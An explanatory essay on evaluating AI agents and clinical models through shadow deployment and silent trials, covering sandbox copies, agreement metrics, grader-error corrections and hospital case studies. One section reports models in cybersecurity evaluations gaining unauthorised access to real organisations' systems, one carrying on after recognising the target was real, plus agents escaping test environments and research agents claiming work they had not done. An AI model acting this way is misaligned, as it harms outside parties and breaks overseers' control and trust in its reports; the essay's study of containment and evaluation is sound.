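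This method counts a different but equally good route as a mistake. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) cites an agent whose success rate was 12% on recorded paths and 36% when it worked on live websites and people judged the result. *ElderBench* (2026), a test of phone agents for older adults, partly fixes this by merging several successful human paths for the same task into a graph and accepting any route through it. A shadow deployment normally has only one path for each case, because the lender won't pay more than one underwriter to process each application.

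The method can also make an agent look better than it is. At each step the agent has all the documents the underwriter requested, including ones it would never have asked for, and it never has to recover from its own mistakes. A high score therefore does not show that the agent could finish a file by itself.

**Working in a copy.** The agent can instead carry out its own actions in a copy of the environment. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) lists what the copy has to include: databases, files, the memory of running programs, caches and sometimes external services. *Planarian* (2026) describes software that can save an agent's local and remote environment together, restore it later, or create a separate branch where the agent can try something.

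Such a copy doesn't include everything the agent can affect. *DeltaBox* (2026), a system for saving and restoring an agent's workspace within milliseconds, undoes only changes made inside the workspace. If the agent wrote to a remote database, undoing that requires support on the database's side. Repeating the agent's actions in a fresh copy isn't a reliable substitute, because timing, background activity and remote responses may change the result, as *BunshinRL* (2026) points out.

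An agent working in a copy can't reach anyone outside it, so if it asks the applicant for a missing invoice, it gets no reply. The lender could have a language model play the applicant, much as OpenAI had one play an agent's tools, but the result would then depend partly on how realistic the model's replies were. The copy also becomes outdated as the real file changes.

**Read-only access.** A third remedy gives the agent access to the live systems but blocks every change. *The Integrator Advantage* calls this a "read-first" agent, which can search, compare and draft. This is simple for software that only reads anyway. *Everyone knows Canary Deployments, but do you know the Dark Read pattern?* describes how the streaming company DAZN tested a rewritten version of the service that chooses what appears on the home screen. DAZN sent the new version a copy of every user request and reviewed the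 differences for several weeks.

An agent's run may have to stop at the first blocked change. If the lender's software only releases a credit report after someone opens a case, an agent that can't open a case can't get the report. A false confirmation that the case was opened would let the agent continue, but from then on it would be working partly in a simulation. Reading can have consequences too, because a lookup may cost money or leave a mark on the applicant's credit file.

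Developers can combine the remedies. The agents in *AURA* (2026), which diagnose faults in recommendation systems, can only read the live data, but they can edit a separate copy of the code. A named person is responsible for every change that goes into use. A similar combination would probably suit the lender, because most of the work is reading documents. Only the agent's requests to applicants would go unanswered, and the lender could at least compare those with the underwriters' requests.

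### Checking that the system really cannot act

A shadow deployment is safe only if the candidate's actions have no effect. With ordinary software, the usual danger is that an action happens twice. *Deploying Machine Learning Models in Shadow Mode* gives the examples of collecting a payment, creating a customer and sending an email. Programmers can find these actions in the code and disable them for the copied request. An agent chooses its own actions, so nobody can list them all in advance, and the barrier has to stop even those that nobody foresaw.

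A failure of this kind came to light in July 2026. OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, and Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, its models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that ran the environment. Neither company knew this until the review, although the earliest incidents dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the unauthorised access either.

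Two teams each believed that the environment was closed, and neither had checked. The same mistake could happen in any shadow deployment, although an agent that reads loan applications, unlike one being tested for hacking ability, has no reason to attack anyone. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Someone who watched the first thousand runs would probably have seen no sign of trouble, but trying to connect to the internet from inside the environment would have exposed the problem before the first run. Anthropic concludes that validating every internet access path beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped.

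The lender can test its own barrier in the same way. Before the agent starts, an employee uses the agent's exact permissions to try to alter a dummy application, send an email to a colleague and reach an outside website. All three attempts should fail, and the lender should repeat them whenever someone changes the configuration. *The Integrator Advantage* recommends giving an agent in production its own identity and only the permissions it needs, instead of a shared account. In a shadow run, a separate identity also lets the lender tell from the records whether the agent or an underwriter made a change.

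The agent's beliefs about its surroundings also matter. Anthropic's models had been told that there was no internet access, and initially took the real systems for part of the exercise. One stopped when it concluded that its target was real, another recognised this but carried on, and the third noticed the signs but persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled incidents. Still, telling a shadow agent that nothing it does is real seems unwise, since that may remove its reason for caution if the barrier fails.

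### Copied data and the cost of running everything twice

A shadow run uses people's personal data a second time, with no benefit to them at the time. For example, a lender might test software on tax returns that sole traders sent only to get a loan. If the candidate runs on another company's computers, the returns also go to a firm that has no part in the loan decision. The log is another copy of the data that someone could steal or misuse.

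Qi and colleagues recommend removing or minimising personal information in agents' logs, but the deleted detail may be the one that explains a disagreement. The insulin researchers stored their data anonymously and saved the full inputs only where the two versions differed. That worked for finding the effects of bug fixes. For the lender, it would leave out the applications that the system and the underwriter both got wrong, so the lender would also need to keep a random sample of the cases on which they agreed.

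The computing load is easier to control. According to the 2019 guide, copying all traffic can require twice the usual capacity at peak times. Service also slows down if users have to wait for both versions. Developers can avoid the delay by running the candidate separately after the incumbent has answered, and they can reduce the load by copying only some requests. GitHub (2016) copied a percentage of requests that varied with the situation when it rebuilt the part of its site that serves users of Subversion, an older system for managing code.

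Sampling suits a website with millions of requests a day, but the lender has only 1,000 applications a month. A 10% sample would contain 100, too few to include many unusual ones. The lender would do better to run the system on every application, for long enough to include the months when tax payments distort sole traders' bank balances. Human review may cost more than the computing. Pan and colleagues found that 74% of the deployed agents they studied depend mainly on people to evaluate them, and an underwriter's review of a disputed file costs far more than a second run of the model.

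## Scoring answers that nobody used

After a month of shadow running, the lender has a log of 1,000 answers. Someone has to decide which were right before the log can count as evidence. The lender can compare the answers with the underwriters' decisions, wait to see who repays, ask experts to grade them, or have another AI model grade them.

### Agreement with the underwriters

Measuring agreement costs almost nothing, because the underwriters' decisions are already on file. But a simple calculation shows how far agreement can mislead. Suppose every application has a right answer, grant or refuse. The underwriters find it with probability a and the system with probability s. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

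agreement = a·s + (1 − a)(1 − s).

With underwriters who are right 90% of the time and a system that is right 95% of the time, this gives an agreement rate of 0.855 + 0.005, or 86%. A system that copied all the underwriters' decisions, including the mistakes, would score 100% while being right only 90% of the time, so a lender choosing by agreement would pick the less accurate system. Such a copy is plausible, since a model trained on the underwriters' past decisions learns to imitate them.

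Agreement can also be high because one answer is common. If the underwriters approve 80% of applications, a program that approves every application agrees with them 80% of the time.

Without the assumption of independent errors, 86% agreement says even less. If the underwriters are right 90% of the time, the system could be right on anything from 76% to 96% of files. It depends on who is right when they disagree. On a yes-or-no decision exactly one of them is, so

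s − a = (share of files where only the system is right) − (share where only the underwriters are right).

In the example with independent errors, the system and the underwriters disagree on 140 of 1,000 files. The system is right on 95 of these and the underwriters on 45, which accounts for the difference of five percentage points. To find out which is better, the lender only needs someone to settle the 140 disputed files.

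To find out how often the system is wrong, the lender also needs grades for a sample of the files on which they agreed. Five of those 860 files contain a shared mistake. With the copying system, there would be 100 shared mistakes and no disputes to draw attention to them.

Mairittha, Phorncharoenmusikul and Worapradidth's *AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)* (2025) proposes a release rule based on agreement. The system runs in shadow while a person decides the same tasks without seeing its answers. Each task on which they differ is labelled "Human-Required". The system's autonomy score is the share of tasks without that label, and the system may go into use if the score reaches a target such as 0.8.

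The system that is right 95% of the time would score 0.86 under this rule, and the copy would score 1. The program that grants every loan would score 0.8, which is enough to pass. A perfect system can score no higher than the accuracy of the people beside it, so it would fail if they were right only 75% of the time.

The best defence of the rule is that it measures how much work people would still have to do. Mairittha and colleagues want to expose products that companies sell as AI but that depend on hidden human labour, and accuracy is a separate question. Giving disputed cases to a person is also a sensible precaution early in a trial, when nobody yet knows who was right. Once people stop deciding every case, however, nobody can see which cases would have been disputed, so the lender can't use the rule to choose which files to send to an underwriter. The rule also counts every shared mistake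 as successful automation.

The evidence for the rule comes from one case study, in which an existing product scored 0.38 and its successor reached 0.85 after three rounds of re-engineering. The 0.38 is the share of decisions that the AI made alone in real use, while the 0.85 comes from the comparison test, so the difference between them is not a clean measure of improvement. Neither number measures how often the systems were right.

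### Waiting for the outcome

Repayment is a better standard than an underwriter's opinion because it is what the lender cares about. But the full result of a three-year loan is not known for three years, and the lender will probably have replaced the model by then. The lender could still run the new model on the old applications and score its answers against the known results.

In the meantime, the lender could use an early sign of default, such as a missed payment in the first three months. It would have to check that early missed payments predict default among sole traders, who may miss a payment only because their income is seasonal.

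A single outcome is also weak evidence about a single decision. A careful borrower may fall ill and default, while a reckless one may win a big contract and repay. If the system gives each applicant a probability of default, the lender can check groups of loans instead. Among loans that the system rated at 5% risk, about five in 100 should default. A system could pass this check by giving everyone the average risk, so the lender should also check whether it gives higher risks to borrowers who default than to those who repay, which AUROC measures.

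Repayment also can't settle disputes over applicants whom the underwriters refused.

### Asking experts to grade the work

Some tasks have no answer key, and no later event shows whether the answer was right. In open-ended research, for example, someone who knows the subject has to read the result and judge it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on such work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using a method they call shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a research paper that is not yet public, and the researchers who wrote the paper grade the agent's answer. As in shadow deployment, the agent does the same work as the incumbents and its result has no effect, but there is no stream of live cases.

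Kirgis and colleagues chose these graders because ordinary peer review is unreliable. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances. The original researchers, by contrast, had spent months on the question the agent was given. The agent could not look up their findings because they were not yet public.

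The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The research question in one was whether developers can control a language model's personality traits by changing its internal weights. In the other, it was how to build a detector that warns when a certain kind of model for tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. For each question, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in API credits to pay for its own use, further credits for computing, and full web access. The six days included a 24-hour extension, which Kirgis and colleagues granted to see the agents' best work.

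The graders rejected both papers, scoring the one on personality 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6. They found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agents did nearly all the engineering themselves, but they dropped those ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the work on tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their API credits unspent.

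Kirgis and colleagues then gave the question about tables to GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, to check whether the failure was specific to one model or its tools. GPT-5.6 Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It used a real dataset whose contents had shifted, whereas Opus had relied mostly on artificial shifts. Otherwise its work had much the same problems, including experiments that were too small and no new contribution.

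Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge two main limits of the study. It covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. The graders might also prefer the approach they had taken themselves, and so score a good answer too low if it took a different one. There is a hint of this in David Africa's review of the paper on personality, where he remarked in an aside that it "basically misses the point of our paper". Some of the graders were also co-authors of the study, and some members of its core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process.

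These biases probably didn't change the verdicts. Africa kept his remark separate from the formal review, whose objections included hand-picked traits and a possibly circular measure of success. AI reviewers that had never worked on the questions made many of the same objections. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which is enough for rejection without review. But two rejections are very weak evidence of how often agents would fail on other questions.

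The team announced further runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and two newer Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Fable 5, on a larger set of papers. No results from these runs seem to have appeared by early October 2026.

To keep the grader from knowing which decisions came from the AI, the lender can put the system's and the underwriters' decisions into the same format, mix them, and give them to a senior underwriter who handled none of the files. Research papers are harder to disguise because the writing may reveal that an AI produced them.

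### Using another model as the grader

Expert grading is slow. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an AI as Normal Technology essay by members of the same team, reports that the team spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs. A language model can grade thousands of answers in that time, but someone then has to check how well it grades. In *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues note that when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, investigators used other agents to search the logs for harmful actions, and acknowledged that this approach had its own limitations and biases.

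Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) also used a model grader to test research agents, on a larger scale. For *Into the Unknown*, they asked ten scientists, most of them connected with US national laboratories, for 15 unpublished research directions and the conditions that a good paper on each would have to meet. Nine agents wrote a paper on every direction. GPT-6 Astra graded the 135 papers against the scientists' conditions, and no paper met them all. The grader failed 114 papers for lack of integrity, most often because a paper claimed work that the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records.

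In *Into the Unknown*, Opus 4.8 failed the integrity check on all 15 of its papers. Kirgis and colleagues read the same model's logs in their own study and found no sign that it had misrepresented its experiments in the final papers. The two studies used different tasks and software, so the graders may not explain the different results. The standards did differ, because a paper in *Into the Unknown* had to pass every item on a checklist. If a grader wrongly fails 1% of items and a checklist has 50, a flawless paper has about a 60% chance of passing, assuming the grader's mistakes are independent.

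Astra was also one of the nine agents, and it passed the integrity check more often than any other, on 11 of its 15 papers. It may have done the best work, but that would be easier to believe if the grader had come from another developer. According to Inc. Russia, a business news site, scientists who checked the grader agreed with it on the direction of the research in every case, but on scientific quality in only about two thirds of cases.

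Two graders may give the same work quite different scores. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two models reviewed the same five AI-written papers. Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave them an average score of 5.4 out of 10, and Muse Wonder gave them 4.1. Gemini gave one paper a 6 and asked for minor revision. Muse gave the same paper a 4, with one review recommending rejection and the other major revision.

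Even a grader that agrees with experts may be less reliable than it looks. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had access to an AI reviewer, which never accepted a paper in fifteen rounds of revision. The experts also rejected the papers, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. Judging a grader requires knowing how often it rejects bad work and how often it accepts good work.

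### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

These two rates are the grader's sensitivity, Se, and its specificity, Sp. If e is the true share of wrong answers, the grader correctly flags a share Se·e and wrongly flags a share (1 − Sp)(1 − e). The measured error rate m is the sum:

m = Se·e + (1 − Sp)(1 − e) = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1)·e.

Solving for e gives

e = (m + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Suppose the grader flags 6% of the loan system's answers, catches 80% of errors and clears 97% of correct answers. The true error rate is then (0.06 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or about 3.9%. Of 1,000 answers, about 39 are wrong, and the grader catches 31 of them. It also flags 29 of the 961 correct answers, so nearly half of its 60 flags are false alarms.

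Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimates based on imperfect medical tests. It works only if the grader flags a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones, a condition stated in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026). Otherwise, the denominator is zero or negative.

An uncorrected score can be too high or too low. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the point at which the two kinds of mistake cancel out. For the lender's grader, this is a true error rate of 0.03 / 0.23, or about 13%. The grader makes the system look worse than it is below that rate and better than it is above it. It also understates improvement. If a new version halved the true error rate from 4% to 2%, the measured rate would fall only from about 6.1% to 4.5%.

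To estimate sensitivity and specificity, the lender needs a calibration set, a group of answers that both the experts and the model have graded. A small set can leave those estimates very uncertain. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On pairs with known answers, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. Its three mistakes on the dissimilar pairs are compatible with a false-alarm rate from about 1% to 9%. If the lender's grader had made three mistakes on 94 correct answers, a measured error rate of 6% could mean a true rate anywhere from zero to about 6%.

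The same study includes this uncertainty in its margins of error by repeatedly resampling both the papers and the two calibration rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give a formula instead. With n answers graded only by the model, and n_wrong wrong and n_right right answers in the calibration set, the variance of the corrected error rate is approximately

[m(1 − m)/n + e²·Se(1 − Se)/n_wrong + (1 − e)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/n_right] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

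Grading more answers with the model shrinks only the first term. When the calibration set has equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the last term for the lender's grader is over 100 times larger than the middle one. The experts should therefore spend most of their effort measuring how often the grader flags correct answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest starting with about ten right and ten wrong answers, then using the results to choose the mix for the rest.

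The correction also assumes that the grader's two rates stay the same from the calibration set to the answers it grades alone. A new version of the loan system may make subtler mistakes that the grader misses more often. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that evaluators can reuse one calibration set for several models only if the grader treats them all alike. The lender can test this by having experts grade some of the new version's answers.

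### Combining a few expert grades with many machine grades

If the experts grade a random sample of the log itself, the lender can measure the model grader's average error directly and subtract it. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. In its simplest form, the estimate is

machine's error rate on the whole log + (experts' error rate on the sample − machine's error rate on the sample).

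Suppose the model grades a year's 12,000 answers and flags 6.0% of them as wrong. The experts grade a random sample of 500 and find 21 wrong, or 4.2%. The model flags 32 of the same 500, or 6.4%, so it overstates the error rate on the sample by 2.2 points. Subtracting this from 6.0% gives a corrected estimate of 3.8% for the whole log.

The estimate is lower than the experts' own 4.2% because the model flagged a larger share of answers in the sample than in the whole log. The sample probably contained slightly more than its share of bad answers. The experts can't see this from their 500 files without the machine grades for the other 11,500.

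A poor grader doesn't bias this estimate, provided the sample is random, because the grader's average error is the same in the sample and the log apart from chance. It does add noise. A refined version called PPI++, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes, therefore gives the machine grades an adjustable weight λ:

estimate = experts' rate on the sample + λ · (machine's rate on the whole log − machine's rate on the sample).

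With λ = 0 the lender ignores the machine, and with λ = 1 it gets the simple form. For a grader that catches 80% of errors and clears 97% of correct answers, the best λ is about 0.5, which gives an estimate of 4.0%. The 500 expert grades then give about as precise an estimate as 800 would without the machine. With λ = 1, the same grader would save the experts almost no work, because its false alarms add about as much noise as its useful grades remove. Even with the best λ, the lender still needs hundreds of expert grades.

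The choice between the two corrections depends on where the expert grades come from. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can be biased if the expert-graded cases differ from the rest, for example if the experts graded only January's applications. The older correction, based on sensitivity and specificity, still works in that case if those two rates stay the same. The lender can draw a random sample from its own log, so prediction-powered inference suits it better. A company that has to borrow expert grades from another product would need the older correction, and would have to assume that the grader's error rates are the same for both products.

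Both methods assume the experts' grades are correct. If the lender's experts are its own underwriters and they undervalue seasonal businesses, a sound loan to an ice-cream seller will still count as a mistake in the corrected error rate.

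## Silent trials and gradual introduction in medicine

Hospitals depend less on experts' grades than the lender does, because they can often compare a prediction with what later happened to the patient. Medical researchers do this in a silent trial, the medical form of shadow deployment. The model makes predictions about current patients, but the clinicians treating them don't see the predictions. Weeks or months later, the researchers score the predictions against the patients' outcomes.

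Hiding the predictions protects patients and avoids biasing the measurement. If a surgeon knew that the model had predicted a child would need an operation, she might be more willing to operate, which would make the prediction seem correct.

### The Toronto kidney trial

A silent trial at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children showed that a model had stopped working altogether. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes the model, which reads ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage of urine. The swelling often goes away by itself, but some children have an obstruction that needs surgery. Doctors usually repeat the ultrasound every three to six months for several years to find out which children need it. Some children also have tests that involve radiation, needles and catheters. The researchers hoped that a prediction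 from the early images would spare children some of these tests.

They trained the model on 1,643 kidney images from 294 children and tested it on a random fifth of the data, where its AUROC was 0.90. At the threshold they chose for flagging, it caught 92% of the obstructed kidneys and cleared 69% of the others.

The silent trial ran from August to December 2020. A research team separate from the clinic recorded the model's predictions at each visit and later collected the surgeons' decisions. Of 523 kidneys, 136 were obstructed. The model's AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing. It flagged every kidney, including the 387 that were not obstructed.

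The researchers and clinicians first suspected that the patients had changed. The children in the silent trial were younger, averaging 35 weeks old compared with 61 in the original data, and 42% of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, up from 36%. Both differences were statistically significant. The researchers therefore gave the model each child's age and the side of the kidney as extra inputs, then tried setting each to zero to see how much it mattered, but none of this helped much.

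The researchers then looked at the image files. The original images were JPEGs, while the new ones were PNGs. Cropping and adjusting the new images in the same way as the old ones made no difference. But when the researchers also saved the adjusted images as JPEGs and loaded them again, the model's performance recovered.

| Version of the model | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Random fifth of the original data | 0.90 |
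| Original | First silent trial | 0.50 |
| Age and side added | First silent trial | 0.51 |
| Age set to zero | First silent trial | 0.57 |
| Side set to zero | First silent trial | 0.54 |
| Images saved as JPEG, age and side added | First silent trial | 0.85 |
| Images saved as JPEG, no age or side | First silent trial | 0.84 |
| Retrained, age and side added | Second silent trial | 0.91 |
| Retrained, no age or side | Second silent trial | 0.92 |

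So the file format caused most of the failure, and the significant differences between the two groups of children explained almost none of it. A test on the original data could not have revealed the format problem because those images were all in the old format.

The researchers had tried several fixes on the first silent trial's data, so the 0.85 might have been partly luck. They retrained the model on both sets of data and ran a second silent trial with 711 kidneys. Its results, the last two in the table, are much better evidence that the fix worked.

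A good AUROC doesn't mean the flags are useful, though. In the second trial, the retrained model that used age and kidney side caught 97% of the obstructed kidneys but cleared only 54% of the unobstructed ones. Only about one in five flagged kidneys was obstructed. That may be acceptable if a flag leads to another ultrasound, but not if it leads to an operation.

Kwong and colleagues also checked whether the model worked equally well for different groups. It caught more than 90% of the obstructed kidneys in every group for which they could calculate a rate. The rate for girls was 100%, but the second trial included only six obstructed kidneys in girls, and a model that misses nearly half of such kidneys could still catch all six by luck.

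The ground truth also has a weakness. The researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if the child had surgery for it, but they acknowledge that the decision to operate can depend on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes. The trial therefore measured agreement with one hospital's surgeons, much as the lender might measure agreement with its underwriters.

### Smaller falls in other hospitals

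A collapse like Toronto's is probably unusual. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes a silent trial at Stanford of 12 models, each of which predicted whether a laboratory result, such as blood sodium, would be abnormal. The eventual aim was to help doctors avoid tests whose results are easy to predict. When a doctor signed an order for a test, the software collected the patient's current data and made a prediction in the background. The laboratory result then showed whether the prediction was right, so five weeks were enough to score thousands of predictions.

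All 12 models had a lower AUROC than on stored data, by about 0.05 on average. For sodium, the AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.71, while for calcium it fell only from 0.80 to 0.79, which could be chance.

Corbin and colleagues suggest that patients or medical practice may have changed since 2021, when the training data ended. They also suspect differences between the research database and the live records. The database may show a value as available when the doctor signed the order, even though the live software could not yet have read it. They also had to match each field in one system to a field in the other, and some matches were imperfect. They recommend that hospitals use silent trial results, when available, to make the final decision on whether to use a model. Their own trial cost less than $300 in cloud computing, although it also needed specialist staff.

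Researchers don't always treat a fall in accuracy as bad news. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (Rigny, Biggart and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London of a model that predicts whether a child with heart disease will stay in hospital for more than three days. The model was right for 88% of stored cases and 77.6% of the 1,052 admissions in a silent trial from January to June 2024. The paper describes the live results as consistent with the earlier ones, although the error rate nearly doubled, from 12% to 22.4%.

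Part of such a fall could come from a change in the mix of patients, because the model recognises long stays more reliably than short ones. If L is the share of long stays, then

accuracy = L · (share of long stays recognised) + (1 − L) · (share of short stays recognised).

On stored cases, the model recognised 91% of long stays and 79% of short ones, and 73% of the stays were long. In the silent trial, it recognised 82% and 70%, and its overall accuracy was 77.6%, which implies that about 63% of the live stays were long. With that mix and the old recognition rates, accuracy would have been about 87%. The change in mix explains only about one of the ten lost percentage points, and the rest comes from worse predictions for both kinds of stay. The model still did better than predicting a long stay for every child, which would have been right about 63% of the time.

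The paper also claims that its models outperform clinicians. For that comparison, six clinicians, some of them not specialists in the field, assessed 50 stored cases. The model they were compared with was not the one that produced the silent results above. The paper gives no clinicians' predictions for the live admissions. If the doctors on the ward had written down their own estimates on the first day of each stay, the silent trial could have compared these with the model's.

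### Trials that don't check the answers

In Greater Manchester, seven hospital trusts silently ran a system that checks chest X-rays for 124 kinds of abnormality. They wanted to use it to decide which X-rays a radiologist should read first, so that patients with lung cancer would be diagnosed sooner. The system processed 13,802 X-rays from family doctors' patients in June and July 2024 (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*). The researchers did not find out which of these patients had cancer. Citing earlier studies, they assumed that 1% of the patients, or 138, had a cancer visible on the X-ray.

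To estimate how many cancers the system would catch, the researchers used older X-rays from 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer. With the final settings, the system marked 95.9% of these as urgent. Applying that rate to the 138 assumed cancers gives 132 caught and six missed.

This was practical, since a two-month trial is too short to follow patients until a diagnosis. The 1% assumption also has little effect on the rate of false alarms, because nearly all the patients are healthy whatever the exact figure. But the researchers left out older X-rays if the radiologist's original report described no abnormality. The 95.9% therefore does not cover cancers that radiologists overlook, where a second reader might be most valuable.

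Bramley and colleagues also report that 99.95% of patients whose X-rays the system did not mark as urgent would be free of lung cancer. This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a system that never marked any X-ray as urgent would score 99% on the same measure. The paper's authors include employees of the company that makes the system and of the company whose platform runs it.

Many silent trials have a similar gap. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) covers 75 articles, selected from 891 that a search of three databases found for 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUROC, but far fewer reported checking the model's outputs against a ground truth from the clinic where it was running. Those checks varied widely in thoroughness.

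The studies also used different names for the method and had different reasons for using it. Researchers call it a silent trial, a silent evaluation or a shadow trial, and another review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), adds "bridge-phase" evaluation. These differences make it hard for a hospital to find earlier trials of a similar tool, and even harder to compare their results.

According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), no formal guidelines for silent trials existed in February 2026. CANAIRI, an international group led by the bioethicist Melissa McCradden, is working on some. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) argue that besides measuring accuracy, hospitals could use silent trials to choose the threshold at which a model raises a flag, check whether the model works equally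 well for different groups of local patients, and test their own data security arrangements.

Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI* describes a still broader "translational trial", which also covers costs, legal questions, environmental effects and staff needs. The group plans to develop its guidance through an international consensus process. A broad trial could catch problems unrelated to prediction. In Toronto, for example, the researchers timed the software and found that a new user could get a prediction in less than a minute. But the guidance would help most if it made the basic check against the clinic's own ground truth hard to skip.

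### What researchers owe a patient whom the model flags

Suppose a model whose predictions are hidden from the doctor flags a patient as likely to attempt suicide tonight. The researchers are running the trial because they don't know whether the model is any good. If they warn the doctor, the trial is no longer silent, but if they say nothing and the model is right, they will have failed to act on a correct warning.

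In *Ethical dilemmas posed by mobile health and machine learning in psychiatry research*, Jacobson, Bentley and colleagues (2020) list among the main questions such models raise what duty researchers have to monitor participants for harm and to intervene. *Specific challenges posed by artificial intelligence in research ethics* (2023), a review of the literature, reports that patients don't agree on whether they would want to know such predictions about themselves, so researchers can't simply tell everyone. Some of the work it covers argues that researchers should first ask whether a model's predictions are good enough to guide a particular intervention.

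The Toronto trial is a strong argument for silent trials. If the researchers had passed on the flags from the first silent trial, they would have given false warnings about 387 of the 523 kidneys. According to Kwong and colleagues, one purpose of the silent trial is to avoid exposing patients to unvalidated predictions.

The argument is weaker when a person can quickly check the flag. If a model reports a collapsed lung on an X-ray, a radiologist can look at the image and see whether it is there, whereas nobody can verify from a baby's first ultrasound that she will need surgery in a year. The Manchester researchers classed some of the system's findings as critical, meaning that they might require urgent action, but reviewed the outputs only afterwards, on anonymised data. Anonymisation protects patients' privacy, but it also prevents a researcher who notices a missed tumour from identifying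 the patient.

A hospital could reasonably make a limited exception to the silence by having a clinician who is not treating the patients review only the most urgent flags. She would check each one against the image or record and contact the treating doctor if she saw the problem herself. The researchers would need to agree on this rule before the trial and record each time she used it, since contacting the doctor could change the patient's treatment and outcome. The exception would make the measurement slightly less clean, but ignoring a collapsed lung to avoid that would be hard to defend.

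Hospitals differ in how they decide whether patients must consent. Great Ormond Street had ethical approval to use anonymous data from routine care and did not ask individual patients for consent. The Manchester trusts classed their trial as a service evaluation, which did not require formal ethical approval. Stanford treated its use of live records as part of the hospital's quality improvement work. In each case, the hospital was already collecting the data, and the model did not affect anyone's care.

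*Extracting Pulmonary Embolism Diagnoses From Radiology Impressions Using GPT-4o* (2025) tested how well a language model could find diagnoses of blood clots in radiologists' reports. An American ethics board waived written consent because the research involved no more than minimal risk, would not have been practicable without the waiver, and would not harm the patients' rights or welfare. The board added the condition that patients should receive further relevant information when appropriate. The condition does not specify whether a correct flag from the model counts as relevant information.

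Other researchers do ask patients for consent. In *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Model for Early Prediction* (2025), a study of delirium in intensive care, a Korean hospital obtained consent from the patients whose data it collected prospectively. Its ethics board waived consent for older records and for a later dataset used to validate the model.

The case for a waiver is strongest if the model has no effect on care and the data stay inside the hospital. But patients may have views on the use of AI even when the risk is low. When the Toronto team surveyed families after clinic visits, 68% of the 44 who responded supported the use of AI in their child's care. Some of the others feared it would replace contact with the doctor, or felt they knew too little about it. Even where the law doesn't require it, a hospital could easily put up a notice in the waiting room that explains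 the trial and lets families opt out.

### Letting clinicians see the predictions

The Toronto hospital follows a three-stage path, which Kwong and colleagues trace to earlier work, including *A Research Ethics Framework for the Clinical Translation of Healthcare Machine Learning* (McCradden, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). Researchers develop a model on stored data, run it silently, and then evaluate it while it influences care. In the last stage, usually only a few clinicians use the model with real patients at first, and researchers watch how they use it.

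DECIDE-AI, a guideline that Vasey and colleagues published in 2022, covers these early live studies. It lists what researchers should report, including how often clinicians agreed with the system, what errors and harms occurred, how users learned to work with it, and whether anyone changed the system during the study. These details help readers see what happened when, for example, doctors ignored a correct warning. The guideline does not set a standard that a system has to meet.

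The London team ran its own small live pilot. When a child arrived in intensive care, clinicians received a predicted length of stay and the records of three similar earlier patients. They rated how useful this information was for 25 cases, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average rating was 4.2 on the day of admission and 4.4 two weeks later.

Rigny and colleagues consider a score in the middle of the scale a good result, arguing that a very high score would mean the system was telling clinicians what they already knew. This is hard to accept, because a doctor who learned something new and important would presumably give a high score. A middling average also doesn't distinguish a system that is moderately useful every time from one that is very useful half the time. The researchers could have asked a more direct question, such as whether the information changed the clinician's plan.

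### Introducing a tool ward by ward

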